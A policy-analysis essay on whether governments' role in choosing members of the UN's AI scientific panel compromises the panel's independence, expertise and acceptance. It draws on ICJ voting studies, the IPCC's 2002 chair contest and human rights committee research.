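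Career concerns can also make experts loyal after they are chosen. Dr Banda works at a public university, so the state may affect her salary, grants and chances of running an institute. Posner and de Figueiredo (2004), in *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, argue that this kind of pressure probably weighs more on judges from authoritarian states, who can't always move to the private sector if they displease their government. The same is probably true of scientists, though a well-known AI researcher can find work abroad more easily than most judges.

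An expert who wants a second term has another reason to stay on good terms with her government. Members of the UN Human Rights Committee serve for four years and can stand again, but only their own country can nominate them. The General Assembly left open whether members of the UN's AI panel can serve again. If they can, they should feel less of this pressure, because they could reapply through an open call without their governments' support.

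Some governments have tried to control an expert directly. According to BISA, an association of international relations scholars, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave advisory opinions in 1989 and 1999 after the home countries of two UN human rights investigators tried to restrict what the investigators could say. Both investigators had the status of "experts on mission", which members of the UN panel also have.

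Loyalty to a government is hardest to detect when an expert leaves something out without being asked to. She might omit a study of her government's phone monitoring from a draft because she fears trouble at home, or because she has never seen the monitoring as a problem. Her colleagues could not tell which from the draft.

Against these sources of loyalty, the UN panel relies mainly on its members' promise to take no instructions and their duty to declare interests.

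| Source of loyalty | Promise to take no instructions | Declaration of interests |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the government | No effect | Little effect, since an opinion is not an interest |
| Dependence on the state for a career | No effect on who pays her | Identifies the employer and funders |
| Hope of another term | No effect | Little effect |
| Instructions | Forbids her to follow them | Little effect |
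| Holding back unasked | No effect | May identify a reason for it |

The signed promise still helps. If an official calls Dr Banda with a request, she can cite it, which is easier than telling him he is wrong.

### Ukraine's objection to Andrei Neznamov

Andrei Neznamov of Russia was the only member whose ties to a state drew a public objection at the February 2026 vote. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, Ukraine's delegate said that he had close links with various Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and that this raised concerns about "a potential conflict of interest".

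Neznamov works for the bank Sberbank but does not run it. The United Nations describes him as Sberbank's managing director of human-centric AI, the scientific lead on AI governance at the AI Research Institute, and the chair of the Russian National AI Ethics Commission. A Russian page, *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, says that he directs Sberbank's centre for human-centred AI and chairs the commission that implements an AI ethics code, which is probably the same commission.

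Neznamov's earlier work gives Ukraine a stronger argument than his job title does. In 2020 he headed a Sberbank centre that did data research for state bodies, and he had co-written Russia's national AI strategy, according to ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020). He may well see the strategy as good policy, in which case he could defend it on the UN panel without prompting. The 2020 appointment was to lead a consultation group for the Council of Europe's committee on AI, so he had already held an international role alongside his Sberbank job, although that was before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

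Neither Neznamov nor Sberbank appears to have replied to the objection in public, and the UN's summary contains no Russian response.

These posts give Neznamov a possible conflict of interest, because such outside ties might affect his judgement, but they do not show that the ties have done so. Ukraine objected almost three weeks before the panel's first meeting, so he had not yet had a chance to influence anything. Evidence of bias would have to show what he argued about a particular passage, and that the passage then departed from the evidence in a way that suited Russia or Sberbank.

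Some subjects would create more of a conflict for him than others. The panel does not cover military AI, which removes the most obvious dispute between Russia and Ukraine. But a passage on state surveillance could concern his government, and one on how banks use AI could concern his employer. The members who work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind are in much the same position with their own employers.

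No delegation objected to Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the Japanese government's committee on AI strategy. This could be a double standard, since Ukraine is at war with Russia and so has its own reasons to oppose a Russian member. It could also be a reasonable distinction, because a professor in Tokyo probably risks less by contradicting his government than a manager at a Russian state bank does. Posner and de Figueiredo make this point about authoritarian states. The United States raised a broader concern about authoritarian influence that day, but did not link it to anything a member had done.

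### How the IPCC lost its chair in 2002

Governments can also replace an expert whose conclusions they dislike. The best-known example is Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who became chair of the IPCC in 1996 and often warned governments about the dangers of fossil fuels.

In February 2001, soon after George W. Bush became president, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent a memo to the White House. He recommended changing the American team working on the IPCC's assessment and delaying the proceedings (Climate Files, *2001 ExxonMobil’s Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*). Lewis (2002) reported for the news service SciDev.Net that he also alluded to the "personal agenda" of Robert Watson, then the IPCC's chair, and asked whether Watson could be "replaced now at the request of the US". The campaign group NRDC made the memo public in April 2002.

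By then the Bush administration had refused to renominate Watson. It backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy economist who said he had learnt of the American support from the media (*Watson Dumped from Climate Panel*, Physics Today, 2002). The election on 19 April was the first contested one for the post (Brown, Guardian, 2002). Pachauri won 76 votes, Watson 49 and José Goldemberg, a Brazilian who entered the race late, seven (*U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*, CBS News).

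The United States' effect on the result is less clear. *April 19, 2002* (All Our Yesterdays, 2022) quotes a Guardian report in which diplomats said Washington had campaigned behind the scenes to turn developing countries against Watson. The American government denied bowing to the oil industry or pressuring others. Many developing countries also wanted one of their own specialists to lead the panel, according to Dickson (2002), which gave them a separate reason to vote for Pachauri. By the March deadline, India had nominated him and no other country had nominated anyone. But Dickson also reported that the United States rejected a compromise in which the two men would have shared the post, so it apparently wanted to remove Watson as well as elect Pachauri.

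The memo included a question about whether Watson could be removed "now", but he stayed for another 14 months, until his term ended. The fixed term gave him some protection until he needed re-election, when his opponents had a chance to replace him. Even then, the United States had only one of the 132 votes. Britain had strongly supported Watson, but a few days after the vote a minister told the House of Lords that Pachauri was "also well respected" and had won a clear majority (Hansard, 2002).

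If the aim was to soften the IPCC's conclusions, it failed. The next assessment, published in 2007 with Pachauri as chair, called warming of the climate system "unequivocal". A chair influences an assessment, but hundreds of authors write it, and the United States had not replaced them.

Watson lost the job because he did not give in to governments, so his defeat shows that governments sometimes punish independence, not that experts give in. His defeat might have made later officeholders more careful, but that would be very hard to detect.

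### How often do judges favour their own countries?

The clearest figures come from courts because judges cast recorded votes. Posner and de Figueiredo examined the 56 cases in which judges of the International Court of Justice had voted on substantive questions since the court opened in 1946. The court has fifteen permanent judges, all of different nationalities. If a country in a dispute has no national among them, it can appoint an extra "ad hoc" judge for that case.

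The table combines their counts for the country that brought the case and the country that answered it, except in the last two rows.

| Judges and the side they could support | Votes for that side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent judges, own country | 49 of 56 | 87.5% |
| Ad hoc judges, country that appointed them | 94 of 104 | 90.4% |
| Judges with no tie to either side, country bringing the case | 656 of 1,356 | 48.4% |
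| Judges with no tie to either side, country answering it | 638 of 1,358 | 47.0% |

Posner and de Figueiredo also compared judges who had heard the same case and still found that they strongly favored their home countries, so the strength of those countries' cases cannot explain the gap of about 40 percentage points.

Permanent judges were almost as loyal to their own countries as ad hoc judges were, which is somewhat discouraging for the UN panel. A single country picks an ad hoc judge, whereas the General Assembly and the Security Council elect permanent judges for nine years. This wider approval does not seem to have made permanent judges much more willing to vote against their own country. But 56 votes is a small sample, and most permanent judges had spent their careers as diplomats, legal advisers or officials for their governments, while most members of the UN panel are academics.

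The votes of the two judges with a direct tie to a dispute often cancel out, so the other judges' votes matter more to the court's decisions. Posner and de Figueiredo estimated that judges without such a tie sided with the country more like their own, in wealth and political system, about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The evidence that they favoured military allies or neighbours was weaker. The published article, *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005), also reported strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states of similar wealth.

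More recent data show a similar pattern. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used the ICJ's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to estimate where each judge stood relative to the others. The divisions among the judges resembled those among their home countries in the General Assembly.

None of this shows why judges vote as they do. Posner and de Figueiredo suggest that judges may identify with their countries, fear for their careers or have been chosen for views they already held, any of which would produce the same votes. An experiment on international arbitrators also found a bias towards the appointing state, according to Shikhelman's (2023) review of the research in *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds*. An experiment has a better chance of separating the effect of being appointed from the effect of being chosen for one's views.

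Shikhelman notes that judges on the European Court of Human Rights also tend to favour their own states. But Erik Voeten's 2008 study of the court found that judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely than others to vote against their own governments, and were also harder on other formerly socialist states. National background can therefore make an expert more critical of her government, perhaps because she knows its failings well. Voeten found no evidence that judges on the court favoured their countries' geopolitical allies.

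### Human rights committees are a closer comparison

The UN Human Rights Committee resembles a scientific panel more than the ICJ does. Its 18 members monitor a treaty on civil and political rights and decide individuals' complaints against states. Governments nominate and elect them, but they serve in a personal capacity. Of the 57 members who served in the period Shikhelman studied, 30 had previously worked in academia.

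Shikhelman collected the 8,317 individual votes in all 571 decisions the committee made on the merits of complaints between 1997 and 2013. She tested whether the state of a right, such as free speech or freedom of religion, in a member's home country predicted how the member voted on that right. It mostly did not. The published version, *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds* (Shikhelman 2025, University of Pennsylvania Journal of International Law), has the same conclusion.

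The main exception concerned immigration and asylum. Members from OECD countries, which are mostly rich and attract many migrants, were more likely to side with the state. In one analysis of these cases that controlled for the majority's vote and the accused state's human rights record, their odds of doing so were about 3.6 times those of other members. If a non-OECD member had a 16 per cent chance of siding with the state, a comparable OECD member would have about a 41 per cent chance.

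For example, a Christian priest from Pakistan complained that Canada was going to deport him, and most committee members found that this would violate his rights. Seven members disagreed, six of them from OECD countries and none from Canada. They may have sincerely believed that the committee should defer to Canada's asylum procedures, or they may have wanted to please their own governments, which faced similar complaints. Shikhelman's data don't show which explanation is correct.

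She did not measure how often members supported their own governments, so her results can't be compared directly with the ICJ's 90 per cent. But they suggest that loyalty depends on the subject. Members seem to have voted fairly independently on most rights, and less so where rich countries had a common interest.

An earlier study of the same committee, Shikhelman's *Geopolitics and Culture in the United Nations Human Rights Committee*, found some geographical and political patterns in the votes, but they usually did not change the committee's decision. Members who had worked in government or diplomacy were, if anything, less likely to side with states. A career in government may therefore be a poor guide to how someone will judge governments, which is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions from the careers of Neznamov and the Safety Report's many official nominees.

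In *Electing the Experts*, Carraro (2019) studied the UN's human rights committees as a group through a survey and 40 interviews. She found a surprisingly high level of independence, given how political the elections are. She attributes this partly to the committees deciding by consensus, which filters out one-sided recommendations from individual members. For example, in 2018 Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador who chaired the Human Rights Committee, made anti-abortion statements that contradicted parts of a text the committee was adopting, according to Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts*. His views apparently did not make it into the text.

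Carraro's evidence is mainly about how independent the committees seem to people involved with them, and those people may not notice a bias they share. The committees also had proportionally fewer officials than the Safety Report's advisory panel, where officials hold about half of the countries' seats. In 2012, diplomats and government officials made up 18 per cent of committee members (United Nations, 2012).

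Some evidence suggests that bias can persist even when experts decide by consensus. *How independent are independent human rights experts?*, by the Swiss think tank foraus, cites a study in which the UN Committee against Torture tended to review American allies more positively. The allies might have had better records in ways that the study did not capture. But if the bias was real, a committee of supposedly independent experts failed to prevent it.

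### Can one loyal scientist change a report?

Many scientists would say this worry is exaggerated, because one loyal member has little influence among the 40 on the UN panel or the roughly 220 people in senior roles on an IPCC volume. Unlike a judge, who only needs to cast a vote, a scientist who wants to change a conclusion has to persuade colleagues, usually with published research that they can check. Outside reviewers may also catch a claim that the research doesn't support. A scientist who repeatedly defended weak claims to help her government would also lose the respect of people who decide whether to publish her papers or invite her to collaborate.

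The ICJ's figures are a poor forecast for an AI panel. ICJ judges decide disputes that one country wins and another loses, often on questions where the law leaves room for disagreement. An AI panel mostly describes evidence, and few of its findings help or harm one country as directly. If Dr Banda summarises research on how accurately a system recognises speech, her government probably doesn't care what she writes.

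But size protects a panel only if its members' loyalties differ. A member who favours Russia may offset one who favours Ukraine, but members whose governments all want the same thing will not offset each other. The immigration cases suggest this, since nearly half of the Human Rights Committee's members came from OECD countries. Most governments use AI in policing or public services, so a panel might be too lenient about those uses even if no single country had much influence.

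Panel members also cannot always check each other's work, because a team of 40 that covers all of AI may have only one or two people who know a given subject well. If Dr Banda were the only specialist in speech recognition and left out the research on phone monitoring, her colleagues might not notice the gap. Outside reviewers would be more likely to notice it if some of them knew the subject and did not depend on the same government.

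Consensus makes it hard for a member loyal to her government to add a claim that the rest reject, but it can make it easier for her to weaken or remove one, because colleagues who need her agreement may accept a vaguer sentence to finish on time. Readers would then see a cautious report with no sign of a dispute. In the Human Rights Committee, 65.5 per cent of the decisions that Shikhelman studied had no separate opinion, which could mean that members agreed or that they did not think a disagreement worth recording.

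When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Britain's delegate urged the panel's members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Outsiders can check a report against the research it cites, but without some record of disagreements they can't tell who pressed for a change or why.

The most useful passages to check would be those where a finding could harm the interests of a member's government, such as passages on state surveillance, AI in elections or limits on exports of AI chips. A weak passage alone would not prove the drafter's loyalty to a government, since scientists also make mistakes and disagree about thin evidence. A stronger sign would be a pattern across several reports of omissions that consistently suited the drafters' governments.

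## Does geographic balance cost scientific expertise?

The nationality cap limits every country to two of the UN panel's 40 seats, or 5 per cent. The United States and China each account for a much larger share of notable AI models and computing power. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 (55 per cent), those in China 35 (33 per cent) and those everywhere else 13 (12 per cent), according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites in its preliminary report. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent.

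If the leading experts come from the same two countries as the models, a panel that admits only four of their nationals will leave out many of them. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they count institutions rather than people. A Nigerian who trains models in San Francisco adds to the American total but would take a Nigerian place on the panel.

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that experts in poorer countries may already lack resources in their jobs, which could make it hard to recruit enough of them and threaten the quality of the research. This is plausible, since panel work is unpaid and takes a lot of time, but it is a problem of time and money rather than ability. If a good scientist has a heavy teaching load, paying her university to cover her classes would help the panel more than giving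 her seat to someone else.

### How much could the cap lower the panel's average?

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose 2,600 people apply, about as many as applied to the UN panel, and half come from Country A. Reviewers give each applicant a single score for expertise. Within each half, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, so about two thirds of applicants score within a point of the average for their half.

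In the first case, both halves average zero. Country A has far more candidates than any other country, but they are no better.

1. Without a cap, the UN takes the best 40 of 2,600, or the top 1.538 per cent. On a bell curve, that means everyone above 2.16 points. Their average equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of candidates above it: 0.0387 / 0.01538, or about 2.52. Around 20 of them come from Country A.
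2. With the cap, the UN takes Country A's best two, who average about 3.2, and the best 38 of the other 1,300. Those 38 are the top 2.92 per cent of their half. Their cut-off is 1.89 and their average is 0.0666 / 0.0292, or about 2.28.
3. The capped panel therefore averages (2 × 3.2 + 38 × 2.28) / 40, or about 2.33. The cap has cost 0.19 points, which is about 0.2 standard deviations.

In the second case, Country A's candidates average one point higher than everyone else. Without a cap, the cut-off is 2.90, Country A wins about 38 seats and the panel averages 3.28. With the cap, Country A's best two average about 4.2, but the other 38 members are the same people as before. The panel averages about 2.38, a loss of 0.9 standard deviations.

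Because the actual concern is about two countries, the table also includes a case in which two countries each supply a quarter of the candidates and get two seats each.

| Countries the cap affects | Their lead in average score | Panel average without cap | Panel average with cap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with half of the candidates | None | 2.52 | 2.33 | 0.2 |
| One, with half of the candidates | 1 point | 3.28 | 2.38 | 0.9 |
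| Two, with a quarter each | None | 2.52 | 2.37 | 0.15 |
| Two, with a quarter each | 1 point | 3.28 | 2.47 | 0.8 |

A loss of 0.2 is small, because it would move the panel's average score only from the top 0.6 per cent of candidates to the top 1 per cent. A loss of 0.9 is serious, because the 38 members from elsewhere would score, on average, about the same as an applicant who barely made the top tenth in Country A.

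The cap therefore reduces the panel's expertise only slightly if a country just has a lot of candidates, but much more if its typical candidate is better than those from other countries. The size of that quality gap probably varies by subject. A large gap seems likely among people who know how to train the most advanced models, since few organisations do it, and much less likely among researchers who study children's use of chatbots or AI in farming.

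The example could overstate or understate the loss of expertise. The UN hasn't published how many candidates each country had, so half is a guess. Reviewers also make mistakes, so passing over high scorers loses less expertise than it would if the scores were accurate. If the correlation between scores and actual expertise were 0.5, the 0.2 loss in the first case would be a loss of only about 0.1 in actual expertise. On the other hand, the example leaves out any expertise lost because the Secretary-General spread the seats more widely than the cap required. The cap alone would have let 20 countries fill all the seats, but the members have 37 nationalities.

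### What kinds of expertise does the panel need?

The example's biggest simplification is that it treats experts as interchangeable. Suppose Dr Banda scores 2.3, the American she displaces scores 2.6, and both work on speech recognition. If the panel already has two people with his speciality and nobody who has tested these systems on her region's languages, it will probably learn more from her. But if nobody on the panel understands how companies build these systems, it may lose more by turning him down.

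The preliminary report includes several findings that a narrower panel might have overlooked. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, but the benefits depended on an existing care network that provided follow-up treatment. The panel also warns that safeguards against misuse may not fit local conditions, citing a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages.

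It is hard to tell whether members from those regions were responsible for these passages, because the panel does not say who wrote what. The findings on Tigrinya and India come from published studies, which a panel without members from those regions could also have read. The preliminary report's sources on language include one study co-written by Anna Korhonen, a Finn who works at Cambridge, and another on African languages led by Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates. Experts can evidently know a lot about a region without coming from it, but someone from the region may be more likely to notice what the literature omits.

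The panel reviews existing research, which also limits how much local knowledge can add. By the panel's own account, most evidence on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and economic studies favour large firms and formal work. A Ugandan member could point out that nobody has studied market traders in Kampala, but she could not fill that gap from her own experience.

Computer scientists dominate the panel, which suggests that geographic balance did not seriously reduce its technical expertise. In *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering. He counted two physicists and one member each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. That leaves about 32 of the 40 members in computing, engineering and related fields. His list has no economist, though the United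 Nations notes that Leslie Teo, who runs a language-model project in Singapore, used to be chief economist at the investment fund GIC.

The panel's own list of evidence gaps suggests that this shortage is more pressing. The panel could not say confidently whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect jobs, or whether existing methods of governing it work. More economists and political scientists might help answer these questions, while more machine-learning researchers from Stanford or Beijing would not help much. The cap excludes very few economists and political scientists, unless most of the well-qualified ones are American or Chinese.

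The panel may lack expertise on one subject, frontier AI systems. Private companies produced 91 per cent of 2025's notable models, and the preliminary report acknowledges that the developers of frontier systems know things about them that outsiders cannot see. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or sources close to them. Someone who had recently worked on such a system might judge that evidence better. But raising the limit on Americans would help only if the extra Americans came from these companies, and it would probably bring in many more professors. Company staff can already apply whatever their nationality, subject to the limit of two per employer.

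Tucker and colleagues also argue that the preliminary report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, with much less on the inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. If they are right, the panel's wide range of nationalities did not produce equally varied priorities. That would also be some evidence against the fear that geographic balance would push technical questions aside. The panel had only about three months, though, and members with a clear research agenda may have an advantage when time is short.

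Outside experts could make up for some of what the members lack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed four working groups, one on AI capabilities and risks and the others on impacts, access and sustainable development. The capabilities group could consult ten American engineers without any of them having a seat on the panel. The panel described its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so the 2027 report will be a better test of this approach. Advisers can explain how a system works, but members decide what to ask them and what to do with the answers, so outside advice is at best a partial substitute for expertise among the members.

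### What happened on the climate and biodiversity panels

Older panels give some idea of who takes part without a nationality cap. *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Kandlikar and Zerriffi, 2011) reports that the IPCC's first four assessments, from 1990 to 2007, had 4,394 authors. More than three quarters were Europeans and North Americans. About 45 per cent of countries, all outside the climate treaty's list of industrialised states, had never had an author.

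Part of this reflects real differences in scientific capacity. Richer and more populous countries had more authors, as did those where more people had been to university. But language mattered too. Among the countries outside the treaty's list, English-speaking ones had 2.5 times the participation of the others. A good command of English is a real qualification for reviewing research that is mostly in English, but it is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Some capable scientists probably missed out because they were less visible to the people choosing authors, or less comfortable with the process. To that extent, an effort to recruit from more countries can find expertise that the usual methods overlook. (The UN panel accepted applications only in English, so it may have missed some of the same people.)

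The IPCC's membership has since become more balanced. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) found that the share from the global south had risen but was still smaller than the north's. For the seventh assessment, Tandon counted 59 authors from Britain (about 9 per cent of the 664 authors and review editors), the most of any country, and 55 from the United States (about 8 per cent).

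France had the most government nominees in IPBES's early expert groups, with 46 of 761, or 6 per cent (Timpte, Montana and colleagues, 2018, *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment*). So on panels that aim for geographic balance but have no national cap, the largest national share has recently been between 6 and 9 per cent, not far above the UN panel's limit of 5 per cent. An AI panel without a cap would probably be more lopsided, because fewer countries lead in AI than in climate or biodiversity research. The American figure for the IPCC may also be unusually low, since the US government had stopped nominating authors.

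Guaranteed seats can be riskier than a cap when a region has few candidates. The clearest case is the committee that selects IPBES authors, which has five seats for each of the UN's five regions. Montana and Borie (2015), in *IPBES and Biodiversity Expertise*, found that Eastern Europe nominated only six people for its five seats in 2013, which left almost no room to reject a weak candidate. By 2015 the region had 15 candidates, and the risk was much smaller. Asia and the Pacific had a different problem in 2013. Its governments could not agree on five names, so they sent ten people in two groups that served alternate years, which probably reduced continuity.

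Regional quotas also did little to widen the range of disciplines. In 2013, four of the committee's 25 members were not natural scientists. In 2015 there were six, three from Eastern Europe and three from the group that includes Western Europe. Every member from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean was a natural scientist by training. Each region chose its own five members, so no region had much reason to consider the overall mix. The UN's Secretary-General was better placed to balance regions and disciplines because he drew up the whole list, but his panel still leans heavily towards computing.

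The larger expert groups were just as lopsided. Timpte and colleagues found that in one round in 2014, 84 per cent of nominees and 80 per cent of those chosen were natural scientists.

Many scientists who count towards the global south's share trained in the north. Corbera's *Who writes international climate change reports?* describes a study he co-wrote of the CVs of people who, like him, were authors on the IPCC's fifth assessment of ways to limit climate change. More of them had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, although the official list showed a much wider range of countries. Corbera doubts that the IPCC can do much about this, since many of the institutions that offer the top academic training are in the north. Timpte and colleagues also found that many IPBES experts from developing countries had earned their doctorates in Europe or the United States.

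Shared training weakens the arguments both for and against geographic balance. If a Brazilian candidate and an American candidate both studied at Stanford, choosing the Brazilian is unlikely to reduce the panel's expertise much, but she may bring less of a new perspective than her nationality suggests. She may still know far more than the American about how Brazilian hospitals or courts work.

Membership figures can also exaggerate how much influence has shifted. *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* reports that author teams have become more diverse, but senior authors only partly so, with clear differences between the IPCC's working groups. In the study Corbera describes, 17 of the 20 authors who had published most with one another had worked on at least one earlier assessment, and half had worked on three or more. A newcomer from an under-represented country can easily end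 up on a team whose other members have known each other for years.

These studies counted who took part, but none measured whether geographic balance made a panel's work better or worse. Measuring that would require something like comparing errors in chapters by more and less balanced teams, adjusted for each chapter's difficulty. For now, there is no direct evidence that geographic balance has improved or damaged the IPCC's or IPBES's science.

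### Does a passport measure the right thing?

By Kherroubi Garcia's count, nine members of the UN panel work in the United States and four in Britain. Counting members by where they work reduces Africa's total from eight to three and places more than half of the panel in Europe or North America. If the cap had applied to country of work, seven of the nine in the United States and two of the four in Britain would have been over the limit.

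The difference is similar but smaller at the IPCC. Tandon found that half of the seventh assessment's authors are citizens of southern countries, while 42 per cent work at southern institutions. More than 50 southern citizens must therefore work in the north.

Kherroubi Garcia does not think that this makes the UN panel's diversity an illusion. He argues that people who move do not stop being Senegalese or Iranian, and that experience of more than one country can improve their science. Some also keep working links with home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Others may have left decades ago and know little about how people in their home countries use AI today.

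Counting members by the country they work in misses those who work for American companies elsewhere. Oweke counts four members at big American technology firms, twice the number of American citizens allowed on the panel. Neither the nationality cap nor the limit on affiliation affected them, because none is listed as American and each works for a different company. At least two of them work outside the United States. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind is in Paris, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Adding those two to the nine members Kherroubi Garcia counts as working in the United States gives at least 11, more than a quarter of the panel, who work either in the United States or for an American company elsewhere.

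The best measure depends on the purpose of the rule. To learn about AI's effects in Kenya, the panel needs people who have worked there recently, whatever their nationality. To avoid relying too much on one company or one country's industry, it needs to know who pays its members. Nationality is a rough guide to both, but it is easy to check and hard to manipulate, which is probably why governments could agree on it.

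The panel has much more access to American research than its limit of two members per nationality suggests, because American universities and companies employ many foreigners who can join as nationals of other countries. China's two members are the only ones who work there, although Chinese institutions produced a third of 2025's notable models. If the cap has left the panel short of knowledge about either leading country, that country is more likely to be China.

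## Does state selection make governments accept the findings?

Aside from expertise, geographic balance may also be useful because governments might be more willing to believe a panel if they helped choose it and can see people from their own country or region among its members.

"Accepting" a panel's findings can mean welcoming the panel, treating its findings as accurate, or changing a policy because of them. Welcoming a panel requires almost nothing of a government, and most government statements about the UN panel so far go no further than that.

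### Why governments might trust experts they helped to choose

One argument for state selection is that a ministry that could nominate candidates and vote on the list has less reason to suspect that a rival has stacked the panel, even if its own candidates lost. Algeria is a small test, since its authorities asked universities for many applications and no Algerian won a seat. When the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, Algeria's delegate still welcomed them warmly and looked forward to their report, according to the United Nations transcript. But Algeria might have been just as friendly to a panel that the Secretary-General had picked alone.

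Another argument is that members can explain the report in their home countries, in the local language, to officials and journalists who already know them. At the June session, the Emirati delegate was "very, very proud" of Tuka Alhanai, the panel's member from the United Arab Emirates, and promised to help publicize the report. Poland's delegate was also proud to have a Polish citizen on the panel. Brazil's delegate said that its member, the computer scientist Teresa Ludermir, "embodies the broader approach that Brazil has consistently advocated for". Seeing its member this way might make Brazil more willing to accept the panel's findings, but it would also worry anyone who fears that members speak for their governments.

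The list of speakers gives a rough idea of whether having a member makes a government more interested. At least 17 of the 30 states that spoke for themselves that day have a national on the panel. That is at least 46 per cent of the 37 countries with a member, compared with at most 8 per cent of the other 156. However, countries with many AI researchers are more likely both to win a seat and to have something to say about AI. Many smaller states also let a regional group speak for them.

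State involvement can also give poorer countries a voice. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* notes that 118 countries, mostly in the global south, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Nominating a candidate may be one of their few ways to influence what the rest of the world hears about AI.

But these countries also have few other sources, which gives them a good reason to use the report regardless of who chose its authors. Morocco's delegate told the June session that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that build it. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. A government with its own AI safety institute can ignore the panel much more easily. If poorer countries rely on the panel most, that won't show that they do so because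 they helped select it.

### Why state involvement might reduce trust

The panel also has readers outside government, and those who distrust governments may discount a report because governments helped choose its authors. Scientists may see membership as a political appointment and decide not to apply. More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 unpaid seats, so there was clearly no general boycott, but that figure doesn't show how many good researchers stayed away.

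The same government connection can also reassure some readers and alarm others. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, described the more than 100 experts behind the 2026 Safety Report as "nominated or supported by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China". This exaggerates the role of governments, which did not nominate the writers, but it presents official backing as a point in the report's favour. Bengio and colleagues also mention the nominations, but add that the experts were independent and had full discretion over the content. Each account presumably includes what its writers expect to reassure readers.

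Outside critics of the UN panel have not focused on nominations. For example, a critique by researchers at Umeå University in Sweden was mostly about undisclosed interests and funding. This is only slight evidence that state selection does little harm, because the UN has not revealed which members governments nominated, so those nominations are hard to criticize.

### What did governments say would make the panel legitimate?

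The table compares what four participants asked for at the February 2026 appointment vote with what they said at the June session. Their requests come from the United Nations summary of the February meeting.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Scientific excellence and independence | Safeguards to keep members' employers out of the panel's deliberations; an account of how it handles disagreements |
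| United Kingdom | Independence, rigour, integrity and diverse perspectives | Details of the panel's methods, and whether it would publish them |
| China | Attention to capacity-building and to countries at different stages of development | Independence and objectivity; practical recommendations |
| Group of 77 and China | Fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance | Impartiality; regional perspectives; recommendations on access to technology |

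In February, only the EU and British speakers used the word "legitimacy". Britain's delegate added that trust in the panel was essential if people were to use its reports widely. China's delegate talked about what the panel should study and did not comment on who had chosen its members.

By June the two camps sounded more alike. France's delegate said the panel's complete independence would determine its legitimacy, as one would expect from an EU member. But Pakistan's delegate also said its credibility would depend on independence, transparency and rigorous methods, and Uganda's wanted it to be "unswayed by competing national or commercial monopolies". Pakistan and Uganda belong to the Group of 77, which in early 2025 had wanted states to elect the panel's leaders. No delegate in June asked to reopen the choice of members. Perhaps the geographical spread of the 40 members had satisfied them,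 or perhaps they saw no point in arguing about three-year appointments.

In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), urged the panel to stay "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States". He argued that confidence in the process and broad ownership of the work depended on keeping the balance that states had negotiated, and he warned the panel not to look only at risks. India has a national on the panel, but its support seems to depend at least as much on which topics the panel covers.

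The delegates of China, Kenya and the Philippines also looked forward to the panel's recommendations, although Bengio had already told the session that it would not make any. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of relevance. A ministry might consider the panel expert and fairly chosen but still put its report aside because it offers no advice on what to do.

### The United States had members on one panel and a nominee on the other

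The United States voted against appointing the UN panel even though two Americans sit on it, so having nationals on a panel is not enough to win a government's support. But the vote is a poor test of whether governments accept experts they choose, because nobody has shown that the US government nominated either American. The timing also suggests that selection had little to do with the vote. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives" at a Security Council debate in September 2025, months before the UN chose anyone.

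The Safety Report is a better test. The Trump administration declined to back the 2026 edition even though its own nominee, the Commerce Department lawyer Abby Warren, was on the advisory panel. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the administration disliked the findings or was simply withdrawing from another international project, as it had from the IPCC in January 2026.

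Backing the Safety Report commits a government to little. Bengio and colleagues state that neither the advisory panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. The other 29 countries supplied a nominee and let their names appear, but this does not mean they agreed with the findings. The American refusal is more significant in one respect, because the administration turned down even this small commitment.

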